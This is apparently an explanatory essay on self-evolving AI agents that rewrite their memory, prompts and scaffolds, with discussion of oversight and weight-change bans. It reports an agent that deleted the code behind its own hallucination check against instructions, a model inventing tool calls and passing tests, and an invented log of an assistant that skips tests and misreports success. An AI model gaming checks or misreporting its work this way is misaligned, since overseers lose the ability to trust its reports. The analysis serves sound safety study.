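In all these systems, people fixed the rule for updating the text. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that also evolves its methods for building and editing its context, without any change to the weights. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts. This is recursive self-improvement, at least in a modest sense, if the test is whether a kept change alters how the next improvement is made. Promptbreeder also meets that test, since it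 evolves the instructions for rewriting its prompts.

### How one wrong lesson spreads

A memory loop stores mistakes as readily as insights. This invented log shows a coding assistant that saves notes and keeps a written routine for checking its work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The payment tests fail because the database server is down. The assistant doesn't notice the cause and saves a note: "Payment tests are unreliable. Ignore failures." |
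| 4 March | A new session loads the note. The server is back, but a payment test fails because of a real rounding error. The assistant reports that the work is finished. |
| 11 March | The assistant updates its checking routine and, because of the note, leaves the payment tests out. |
| 19 March | The user asks for a refund feature. The assistant builds it, runs the shortened routine, sees no failures and records a success. |
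| 27 March | A customer receives the same refund twice. The user finds the note and deletes it. |
| 28 March | The assistant still skips the payment tests, because the checking routine hasn't changed. |

After 11 March, the assistant no longer runs the tests that could have contradicted the wrong lesson, so its record of success looks better than before. Deleting the original note would not remove the lesson, because the assistant has already copied the conclusion into another file. To undo a lesson, the user has to find everything the agent built on it.

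How often agents store wrong lessons depends partly on how accurately they judge their own work. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the model that judged success and failure on the shopping tasks was right only 72.7% of the time. They also simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar for any accuracy between 70% and 90%. This is reassuring about average performance across many different tasks, but an assistant that works on one codebase for weeks is at more risk because it can apply the same wrong lesson each time a situation recurs.

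### Whether agents use what they store

A higher score with memory doesn't prove that the content of the memory caused it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by tampering with the memory and checking whether performance changed. They used four existing memory systems, including ReasoningBank, on nine benchmarks ranging from trivia questions to online shopping. The models ranged from a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

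They distinguished raw experience, the step-by-step record of an earlier attempt, from condensed experience, the lessons a model had distilled from such records. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, garbled them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

Tampering with the raw records usually hurt performance badly, but tampering with the lessons mostly made little difference, even in ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols barely did. Part of ReasoningBank's benefit may therefore come from having any block of text in that position. Larger models scored higher overall but were no more sensitive to the content of the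 lessons.

Zhao and colleagues offer several explanations. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision. When they measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, they found that the lessons contributed little and the record of the current task contributed most. On factual questions, the model often knows enough already and doesn't need past experience.

Stored lessons can still do harm. Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which the agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. Some lessons had led it away from what the user wanted. Others had led it to rely on an outdated page layout or to stop before checking the result. In these cases the content of the lessons, or at least their presence, affected the agent's behavior. An average success rate can stay flat because lessons help in some tasks and hurt in others, or because the model ignores them, and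 the experiment can't fully distinguish the two.

A regulator can't reliably predict how an agent will behave by reading its notes, because the agent may disregard them.

### Learning one job and losing another

Most tests of these methods use one type of task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested what happens when the type of task changes. They used Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model from July 2026, with its weights frozen. The agent worked through blocks of 50 tasks, each block of one type: database queries, requests that require calling software tools, or simulated science experiments. Nobody told the agent when a new block began. After every block, they tested it on held-out tasks of all the types in the sequence, with eight attempts at each.

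They measured how much the agent learned about each type during its own block (plasticity, $P$) and how much it lost while working on the others (stability, $S$):

$$P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(A[\tau_k,k]-B_k\big), \qquad S = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(I_k+F_k\big)$$

$A[\tau_k,k]$ is the accuracy on type $k$ at the end of its block, and $B_k$ is the accuracy before any learning. $I_k$ is the average accuracy lost on that type before its block began, and $F_k$ is the accuracy lost between the end of its block and the end of the sequence. An agent that never lost accuracy would have $S=0$.

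The table gives averages over four sequences, in percentage points. The starting accuracy was 62%.

| Method | What it changes | Gain at the end | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Lessons it retrieves by similarity | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | A section of the system prompt | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory, skill files and program code | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

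All three methods improved the agent somewhat on average, but GEPA had both the largest gains and the largest losses. Its prompt applies to every task, so a rule added for one task affects all the others. In one sequence, the agent spent two blocks on databases, and its prompt filled up with instructions to explore the database before answering. The agent then scored 6.8 points lower than at the start on a type of request it had not yet seen. These requests lacked necessary information, and the agent ran exploratory lookups when it should have asked the user.

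GEPA also lost earlier lessons as it worked on later tasks. When the same sequence moved on from databases, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice into one, cutting the text from 3,386 characters to 1,034. By the end of the sequence, it had lost the four points it had gained on one of the databases.

The sharpest losses came when two similar-looking tasks needed opposite behaviour. In one block, the agent had to ask the user for missing information. In the next, the user had supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA first raised the share of incomplete requests on which the agent asked for clarification to 29.8%, then cut it to 11.2%. Accuracy on these requests fell from 15.5 points above its starting level to 2.5 points above it. ReasoningBank doesn't overwrite anything, but the two kinds of request use almost the same words, so by the end the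 agent was retrieving a lesson from the wrong kind for 52% of the incomplete requests.

Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current type of task. In two of the four sequences, this check rejected at least half of the proposed edits, which kept the agent stable but also stopped it from learning much. Without the check, stability fell to −3.1 in one of these sequences and −5.5 in the other. Such a check protects only against edits that lower accuracy on the tasks it tests. In the other two sequences, Meta-Harness was the least stable of the three methods even with the check.

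These results come from one model and fairly short blocks, and the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, without the detailed feedback that GEPA was built to use. A longer run with better feedback might give different results. Training can cause a similar problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on a few recent interactions is known to erode its general abilities. Still, the results show that a change of text can affect an agent's behaviour beyond the task it was meant for. A user who approves a new instruction because it helps with databases may not realise that it also makes the agent less likely to ask before acting on other tasks.

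### Editable files in deployed assistants

By 2026, assistants that write their own memory, such as Claude Code, were ordinary products. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, keeps its standing instructions in text files that it can edit. Such an edit resembles a GEPA update because the new text applies to every later task.

GEPA keeps a new prompt only after it scores better on a set of tasks. An assistant that edits its instructions while working usually has no such test and relies on its own impression that the change is an improvement. The gains researchers measure therefore may not carry over to deployed agents, but the interference between tasks probably will.

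Companies can set up their agents so that changes are easier to track. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a design from engineers at Snap, puts an agent's instructions, permitted tools and limits into one structured file with a version number. A reviewer can compare two versions line by line, as programmers do with code. The design also lets the agent condense its experience into memories that persist across sessions, without retraining. These memories accumulate, so an unchanged file doesn't prove that the agent still behaves as it did when somebody approved it.

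The operator, who runs the agent and holds its files, is best placed to see such changes. An operator can open the instruction file, look through the memory and restore an earlier copy if one exists, but there may be too much to read. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, the text that the agent builds for itself ranges from 1,500 tokens to 86,000, about the length of a novel.

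Reading every line of a prompt might not reveal its effects either. Agrawal and colleagues also ran their loop in reverse, searching for prompts that lower the score while still describing the task correctly. One such prompt mixed remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into ordinary instructions. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10% because it ended most of its responses with a literal placeholder instead of an answer. A reviewer would probably have found the trivia odd, but would be unlikely to have predicted such a large drop.

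The model's provider sees much less. If the provider hosts the model, the current instructions and any retrieved notes pass through its servers. But each request contains only the text in use at that moment, and doesn't normally show whether a person or the agent wrote that text, or what it replaced. Notes that the agent didn't retrieve stay on the operator's machine. A provider that kept the requests could compare them over time, but it would first have to work out which ones came from the same agent. If the operator runs an open model on its own hardware, the provider sees nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran their main ACE experiments on an open model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

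## Whether a change of text can do what a change of weights does

Searching for better prompts can raise a frozen model's scores more than a modest training run does. One mathematical result seems to go further, because it implies that a prompt acts on a model just as a weight change would. If every weight change had a text with the same effect, a model barred only from editing its weights could still change its behavior in all the same ways.

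Let $f_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ that reads a text $c$ (a prompt or a stored note) and then an input $x$. The text $c$ and a weight change $\Delta$ are interchangeable if

$$f_\theta(c,x) = f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Saying that a change of text can do the work of a change of weights could mean that every text has a matching weight change, or that every weight change has a matching text. The loophole depends on the second meaning, since an agent that may not change its weights needs a text to use instead. The mathematical result shows only the first, and it allows a different weight change $\Delta$ for each input.

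### A different weight change for every input

Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer produces a vector for each word using information from the words before it. A small network then multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights. A prompt influences later words only through attention, by shifting the vectors that the matrix multiplies.

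Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the block would give the same output if someone removed the prompt and changed the matrix. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output without the prompt, $a+d$ its output with the prompt, and $W$ the matrix. Then

$$W(a+d) = (W+\Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This is easy to check, because multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $Wd$. For a small example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, with $a=(1,0)$ and $d=(0,1)$. Then

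$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With the prompt, the output is $(1,1)$. With the changed matrix and no prompt, it is also $(1,1)$.

Now suppose the prompt doesn't affect a second input, $a=(1,1)$, so $d$ is zero. With the prompt, the output stays at $(1,1)$, but the changed matrix gives $(1,2)$. A different matrix could match the prompt on both inputs. But if the prompt also doesn't affect a third input, $a=(0,1)$, no fixed matrix can match it on all three. A real model processes far more inputs than that, so a prompt is not in general equivalent to one fixed edit to the weights.

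Dherin and colleagues tested the full version of their formula on a ten-layer transformer that they had trained on linear regression (predicting numbers from example pairs). The model's outputs with the prompt and with the changed weights differed by only about $10^{-6}$. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that models learn anything from prompts, because the formula also holds for a meaningless prompt and an untrained model. A more informative experiment compared the implied weight changes with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions.

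They also looked for a single fixed change that would approximate a prompt's effect on many inputs. In a one-layer transformer, they fitted such a change to as many as 100 inputs. The more inputs they used, the better it worked on new ones. This is encouraging for approximate conversion, at least on a toy problem with inputs all of the same kind.

The computer never calculates $\Delta W$ when it runs the prompt, and the weights file does not change.

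### Weight changes that no prompt can match

The evidence on whether text can reproduce a change of weights is less favourable to the loophole. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies prefixes, which are lists of numbers that a developer finds by training and inserts before the input at every layer. Most prefixes correspond to no text, but every text prompt has a corresponding prefix, so anything that is impossible with a prefix is also impossible with a prompt.

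An attention layer divides each word's attention among the available words in shares that add up to 1. Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one word, 30% to another and 10% to a third. If a prefix takes half of the total, the shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, but their proportions stay the same. When a prefix of length one takes a share $\alpha$, the layer's output changes from $t$ to

$$t' = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,t$$

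where $v$ depends only on the prefix. The prefix can push the output towards $v$, but it can't make the layer look for different things in the input. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that determine the shares.

Petrov and colleagues illustrated this with a small transformer that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but training a prefix did not, because the model still attended to the smallest numbers first.

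This limit is exact only for a single layer with a given input. In a deeper model, a prefix changes what the first layer passes on, so later layers can attend to different things. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes do alter attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes alter them more. Prefix training still performed badly in those experiments, so its weakness probably has another cause. Large models are also trained on far more than one way to sort a list, and Petrov and colleagues accept that a prefix can bring out skills from that training and combine them to solve similar new tasks.

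Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, by an argument that doesn't depend on attention. They treat a trained model as keeping a range of hypotheses about what it is reading and narrowing them down as it reads, so a good prompt is one that gives the model well-chosen evidence.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%. They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Text is enough for this in principle, because a long enough run of flips with the right proportion of heads leads the network to predict as it should for that coin. The researchers also tried a task with two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance, picking one at random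 for each sequence. The ideal predictor for this task rules out every chance of heads except those two. No run of flips can make these networks do the same, because mostly tails points to a low chance of heads, mostly heads to a high one, and an even mixture to a fair coin. Training the weights did adapt the networks to the two-coin task.

A prompt also fails if the task needs behaviour unlike anything in the original training. Genewein and colleagues admit it's hard to say what counts as new for the largest models, whose training covered so much. This matters a great deal for a ban, because if almost every useful skill is already in the weights, text can bring out almost all of them.

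### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Other papers appear to prove the opposite. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer can compute anything a computer program can, if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a program, with instructions such as moving one cell along a tape or writing a 1. The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and writes down each step.

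Transformers can also approximate a very broad class of continuous functions. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves this even for a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a related result for pretrained transformers with prefixes.

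These results are compatible with the limits above because they concern different models and different prompts. Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights for the purpose and assumed exact arithmetic. Nobody has shown that a commercial model's weights work as such an interpreter, and an agent with a terminal can run an ordinary program anyway. Hsu and Lai used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that replace words. An agent can't write a soft prompt by editing a text file, and it could use one only if the model's host accepted such input.

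Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, found several limits on what ordinary text prompts can do when they aren't extremely long compared with the answers. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers just by changing the prompt. Part of the reason is that there are too few prompts. With a ten-word vocabulary, there are ten one-word prompts but ten billion ways to assign one-word answers to ten one-word questions.

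The length of the prompt also matters. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades as the answer goes on. If it is much longer than the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions that have the same length and end in the same word. Yu and colleagues prove that these effects eventually appear, but not at what length they appear in any particular model. Agents have worked with self-written contexts of up to 86,000 tokens, so a prompt may have to be very long before the second effect appears.

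Even if a suitable prompt exists, the agent has to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But an agent doesn't need the best prompt. GEPA looks only for an improvement and often finds one within a few thousand attempts. We can't predict how far such a search will get on a real model from the proofs that a perfect prompt exists or the proof that it is hard to find, so experiments are a better guide.

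### Learning from context and learning from training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information either in its prompt or as fine-tuning examples, then asked about what the information implied but didn't state. Most of the material used invented words, so the model couldn't already know the answers.

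| Material | Example of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | Learn who directed a film from sentences that begin with the name, then name the director from a description | Nearly perfect from context, nearly zero after fine-tuning |
| Invented comparisons | Learn that femp are more dangerous than glon, then compare glon with femp | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | Learn that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then relate troff to yomp | Context much better |
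| An invented hierarchy of 110 categories | Combine facts from 2,200 short articles | Context moderately better overall, with little advantage for categories that the articles barely mention |

The fine-tuned model failed on the celebrities because it kept choosing names that had appeared as answers during its training, whatever the question was.

Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training material, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as putting the original material in context, and sometimes better. The original fine-tuning had apparently failed because the data never spelled out these consequences, not because the weights couldn't hold them.

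Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught 18 open models artificial languages, each a set of symbol strings generated by a grammar. The models saw up to 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and were tested on whether they gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with a few wrong symbols. Fine-tuning was better on new strings from the same language, although a few models came close with context alone. On related languages that the models hadn't seen, the two methods did equally well.

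The difference probably comes from what each experiment tested. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can reason from a few stated facts, which is easier when the facts are in its context, while Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it can absorb a pattern spread over many examples, which is closer to learning a skill. The models also differed. Ghosh and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion weights and found that larger ones learned better from context but not from fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues used only one model.

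If this explanation is right, a ban on weight changes would barely hinder an agent that needs to remember that the project's tests require a database server. A note would probably work better than training on that one sentence, as long as the model uses the note. The ban would hinder the agent more if it needed to become fluent in an unfamiliar programming language.

### The running cost of text

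A weight change costs a lot once, while a prompt costs a little every time. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that methods which leave the weights alone have to supply the information again for every query. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example took about $6\times10^{18}$ operations. Reading a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so for the same model of 100 billion weights, a memory of 10,000 tokens costs

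$$2\times10^{11}\times10^{4} = 2\times10^{15}$$

operations per call. After 3,000 calls, the agent has spent as much on rereading its notes as the training would have cost. A busy coding agent could make that many calls in a couple of weeks. Providers can reduce this cost by saving and reusing the computation for text that doesn't change. For most agents it is therefore an expense to manage rather than a barrier.

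Space is a tighter limit, because everything the agent has learned competes with the current task for room in the context window, and models become less reliable before the window is full. Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size for the in-context tests because longer text caused interference. An agent can keep a large library of notes and retrieve only those that seem relevant, but then it depends on retrieving the right ones.

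### Turning notes into weights

Context distillation converts a prompt into a weight change. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it as training in which the same model is both teacher and student. Only the teacher receives the prompt, and training adjusts the student's weights until it behaves as if it had received the prompt too.

In the version described by *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the answers that both models are judged on. If $c$ is the prompt, the training minimises

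$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)}\ \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

For the note about the database server, this works as follows:

1. The student gets a request to run the project's tests, without the note.
2. It starts to write a response $y$.
3. At each word, the teacher, which has the note, works out how likely it would have been to choose each possible next word.
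4. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and training changes the student's weights $\theta'$ to reduce the difference.

After enough requests of this kind, the student starts the server without being told to. The developer can delete the note.

The same method can train a model to do the work of a scaffold. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes an image generator inside a program that refines each prompt and checks the results. Training gives the generator the benefit of the refined prompts, so it can work from the user's original request.

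Distilling a prompt into a model's weights doesn't perfectly reproduce the prompt's effect. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that a distilled model can perform worse when someone gives it the original prompt again. If the distillation were perfect, repeating the prompt would presumably make no difference. A modified training method reduced this harm in 12 of 14 test configurations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points.

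Distillation is also slow because each new prompt needs its own training run. *Encode Once, Answer Many* proposes replacing these runs with a general mapping learned in advance. If such methods become reliable, turning a note into weights could take little more effort than saving it as text.

A weights-only ban becomes less effective as an agent accumulates notes. An agent could obey the ban for a year and collect thousands of notes, which its developer could then use in one training run to put many of the lessons into the weights. If the ban covers only changes that the agent initiates, a training run that the developer chooses might not violate it. There is no equally general way to turn a weight change into text. An agent can add a new habit to its instructions, but it can't give the frozen model a skill it lacks by writing that skill down.

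### What "functionally equivalent" can mean

Dherin and colleagues call two computations functionally equivalent if they give identical outputs. If a law used this phrase to ban any change functionally equivalent to a change of weights, its reach would depend on whether the outputs had to match on one input or on all of them. If one input is enough, every message a user types is equivalent to some weight change, and the law would ban ordinary conversation. If one fixed weight change has to match the text on every possible input, hardly any prompt qualifies, and the law wouldn't cover the instruction files and memories it was written for.

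A workable definition of equivalence has to specify the tasks and the allowed difference in results. For example, an agent with a new instruction file and an agent with new weights could count as equivalent for database work if their success rates on an agreed set of database tasks differ by less than two percentage points. A regulator can test that, but the result wouldn't show that the two agents behave similarly on other tasks or are equally safe.

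## Agents that rewrite their own tools and scaffold

An instruction or a note affects an agent only when the model reads and acts on it. The scaffold, the program around the model, controls how often the model runs, which tools it has and what happens to its answers. An agent that edits this program can make changes that don't depend on the model following instructions. For example, it can have the program attempt every task three times and submit the best attempt.

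### The loop

Most systems that edit their own scaffold repeat the same cycle:

1. The agent works on some tasks while the program logs what it does.
2. The agent, or a separate model, reads the logs and the agent's source code and proposes an edit.
3. The agent makes the edit in a copy of its code.
4. The program runs the edited copy on test tasks.
5. A fixed rule keeps the new version or drops it.

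*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this cycle from ordinary debugging. When an agent fixes a bug in a user's program, passing tests show that the fix works, but the agent stays the same. To show that an edit improved the agent, researchers have to compare the old and new versions on tasks that weren't used to produce the edit.

The idea of a system that rewrites its own code is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical design, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help, and such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) used a language model to improve a program that improves other programs, relying on measured results instead of proofs. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went further by letting an agent rewrite its code in the computer's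 memory while it was running, including the code that did the rewriting. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the agent scored 64.2% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 53.4% for the best earlier automatic method. On difficult science questions, it scored about the same as that method.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented case is *Darwin Gödel Machine* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ACE. The starting agent was deliberately simple, with a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only overwrite a whole file.

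The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for a new feature. The parent then adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

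The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working descendants. An agent with success rate $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and the system picks agents in proportion to their weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. One that solves only 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. This gives the system a way out when its best agent has stopped improving.

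The program tests new agents in stages to save money. Each agent first gets 10 tasks, and 50 more if it passes. On the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, the strongest candidates were tested on a total of 200 tasks. On the other benchmark, Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages, the agents ran on the smaller model o3-mini during testing.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each benchmark. They also ran versions with parts of the design removed. Scores are percentages of tasks solved on subsets of each benchmark.

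| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later version, and the agent hardly improved at all.

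The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, none of it for training. Only about half of the agents it produced could still edit code.

The 50% score isn't a reliable measure of how well the agent fixes software. OpenAI audited this version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems it checked had tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Comparing the scores of different versions of the agent is still informative, because they all used the same model and faced the same faulty tests.

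Another problem is that when a system picks the best of many agents, it partly selects for luck on the tasks it used to compare them. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used for comparison, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark.

### What the successful edits did

The edits that helped were ones a competent programmer would have made. One agent started with a tool that overwrote whole files. It replaced this with a tool that swaps a specific piece of text for another and makes no change if the text to be replaced appears more than once. Many later improvements built on this version. Another agent had tried to solve the same problem with a more elaborate tool for editing by line or by word. Later edits let the agent view part of a file, try a task several times, take its earlier attempts into account and use a model to choose the best solution.

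None of these edits gave the model new knowledge. They removed obstacles and spent more computation on each task. This could explain why the improved scaffold sometimes helped other models a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues tested the starting agent and the best agent from each run with models that the search hadn't used:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
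|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. They clearly do on SWE-bench, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot is weak evidence. The edits from the Polyglot run may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

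The scaffolds also carried over between benchmarks. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score and nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%.

### Gaming the check

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the agent. The fault was that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and imaginary results. In one log, it described six passing tests that it had never run.

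To detect this, the researchers had the program add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points by using real tools and avoiding such imitations.

One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting tool calls from its output when no tool had run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers the check relied on, against explicit instructions. The model still invented tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

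The agents couldn't see the check's code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this sort of gaming happened more often when agents could see the code. Hiding the check therefore helps but isn't enough, because the agent can still edit the part of the scaffold that supplies the check's evidence. A developer could prevent this particular trick by recording tool calls outside the code the agent may edit.

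### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step that turns its failures into feature requests, which people wrote and which works only for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit its own code, so it can change how it makes later edits. In the main experiments, the methods for choosing which agents to modify and for scoring them stayed fixed.

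On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as its predecessor had. The two systems differed more on tasks outside coding, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The figures are medians of five runs on held-out tasks.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
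|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full hyperagent did at least as well as the version people had adapted by hand, although the difference isn't statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guessing in that format would be correct half the time, so the jump from zero overstates the improvement.

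Some hyperagents had written code to track scores across versions and to store their conclusions about earlier edits in a memory. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that the most accurate version was too harsh on papers and that a later one was better balanced but less accurate, and it proposed combining the strengths of the two. These additions are modestly recursive because they shape the system's next edits.

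### Other self-edited harnesses of 2026

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the editing agent much more to read. The agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, can read a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical run tests about 60 versions over 20 rounds.

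On three text classification tasks with a frozen open model, the best version averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the memory system with separately stored entries. It also used less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry task it did slightly worse than ACE. On 200 olympiad-level math problems, one scaffold raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search hadn't used.

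Access to the full logs greatly improved the editing agent's results. The median version reached 34.6% when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 50% when it had the full logs.

In the classification experiment, one agent improved the scaffold of a different model, so this wasn't strictly self-modification. But the method allows the same model to fill both roles.

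Small edits can also help. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, found that coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by over 2%. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a search that produced much the same edit. The new code warns the model when its submission contains no changes, and sends it another message when it is about to run out of steps or time. The original prompts and the model stayed the same.

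*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) collects results from several other systems. One raised an agent's success rate on TerminalBench-2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds. HarnessX gained an average of 14.5% across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It gained nothing on GAIA, whose tasks vary widely, until it kept separate variants of the scaffold.

### What limits the gains

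A scaffold can only use abilities that the model has. With the scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, o3-mini solved 33% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5%. The model also limits the quality of its edits to the scaffold. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. Training the model along with the scaffold can improve results further, and HarnessX gained another 4.7% this way.

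The test is another limit, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended on its user to weed out the useless ones. Modern systems mostly avoid this dependence by working on code, where a failed test or an error message gives clear feedback. *EMHO* (2026) notes that researchers have studied scaffold optimisation mainly in such settings. An agent that writes legal advice would have no test that is as reliable and easy to run.

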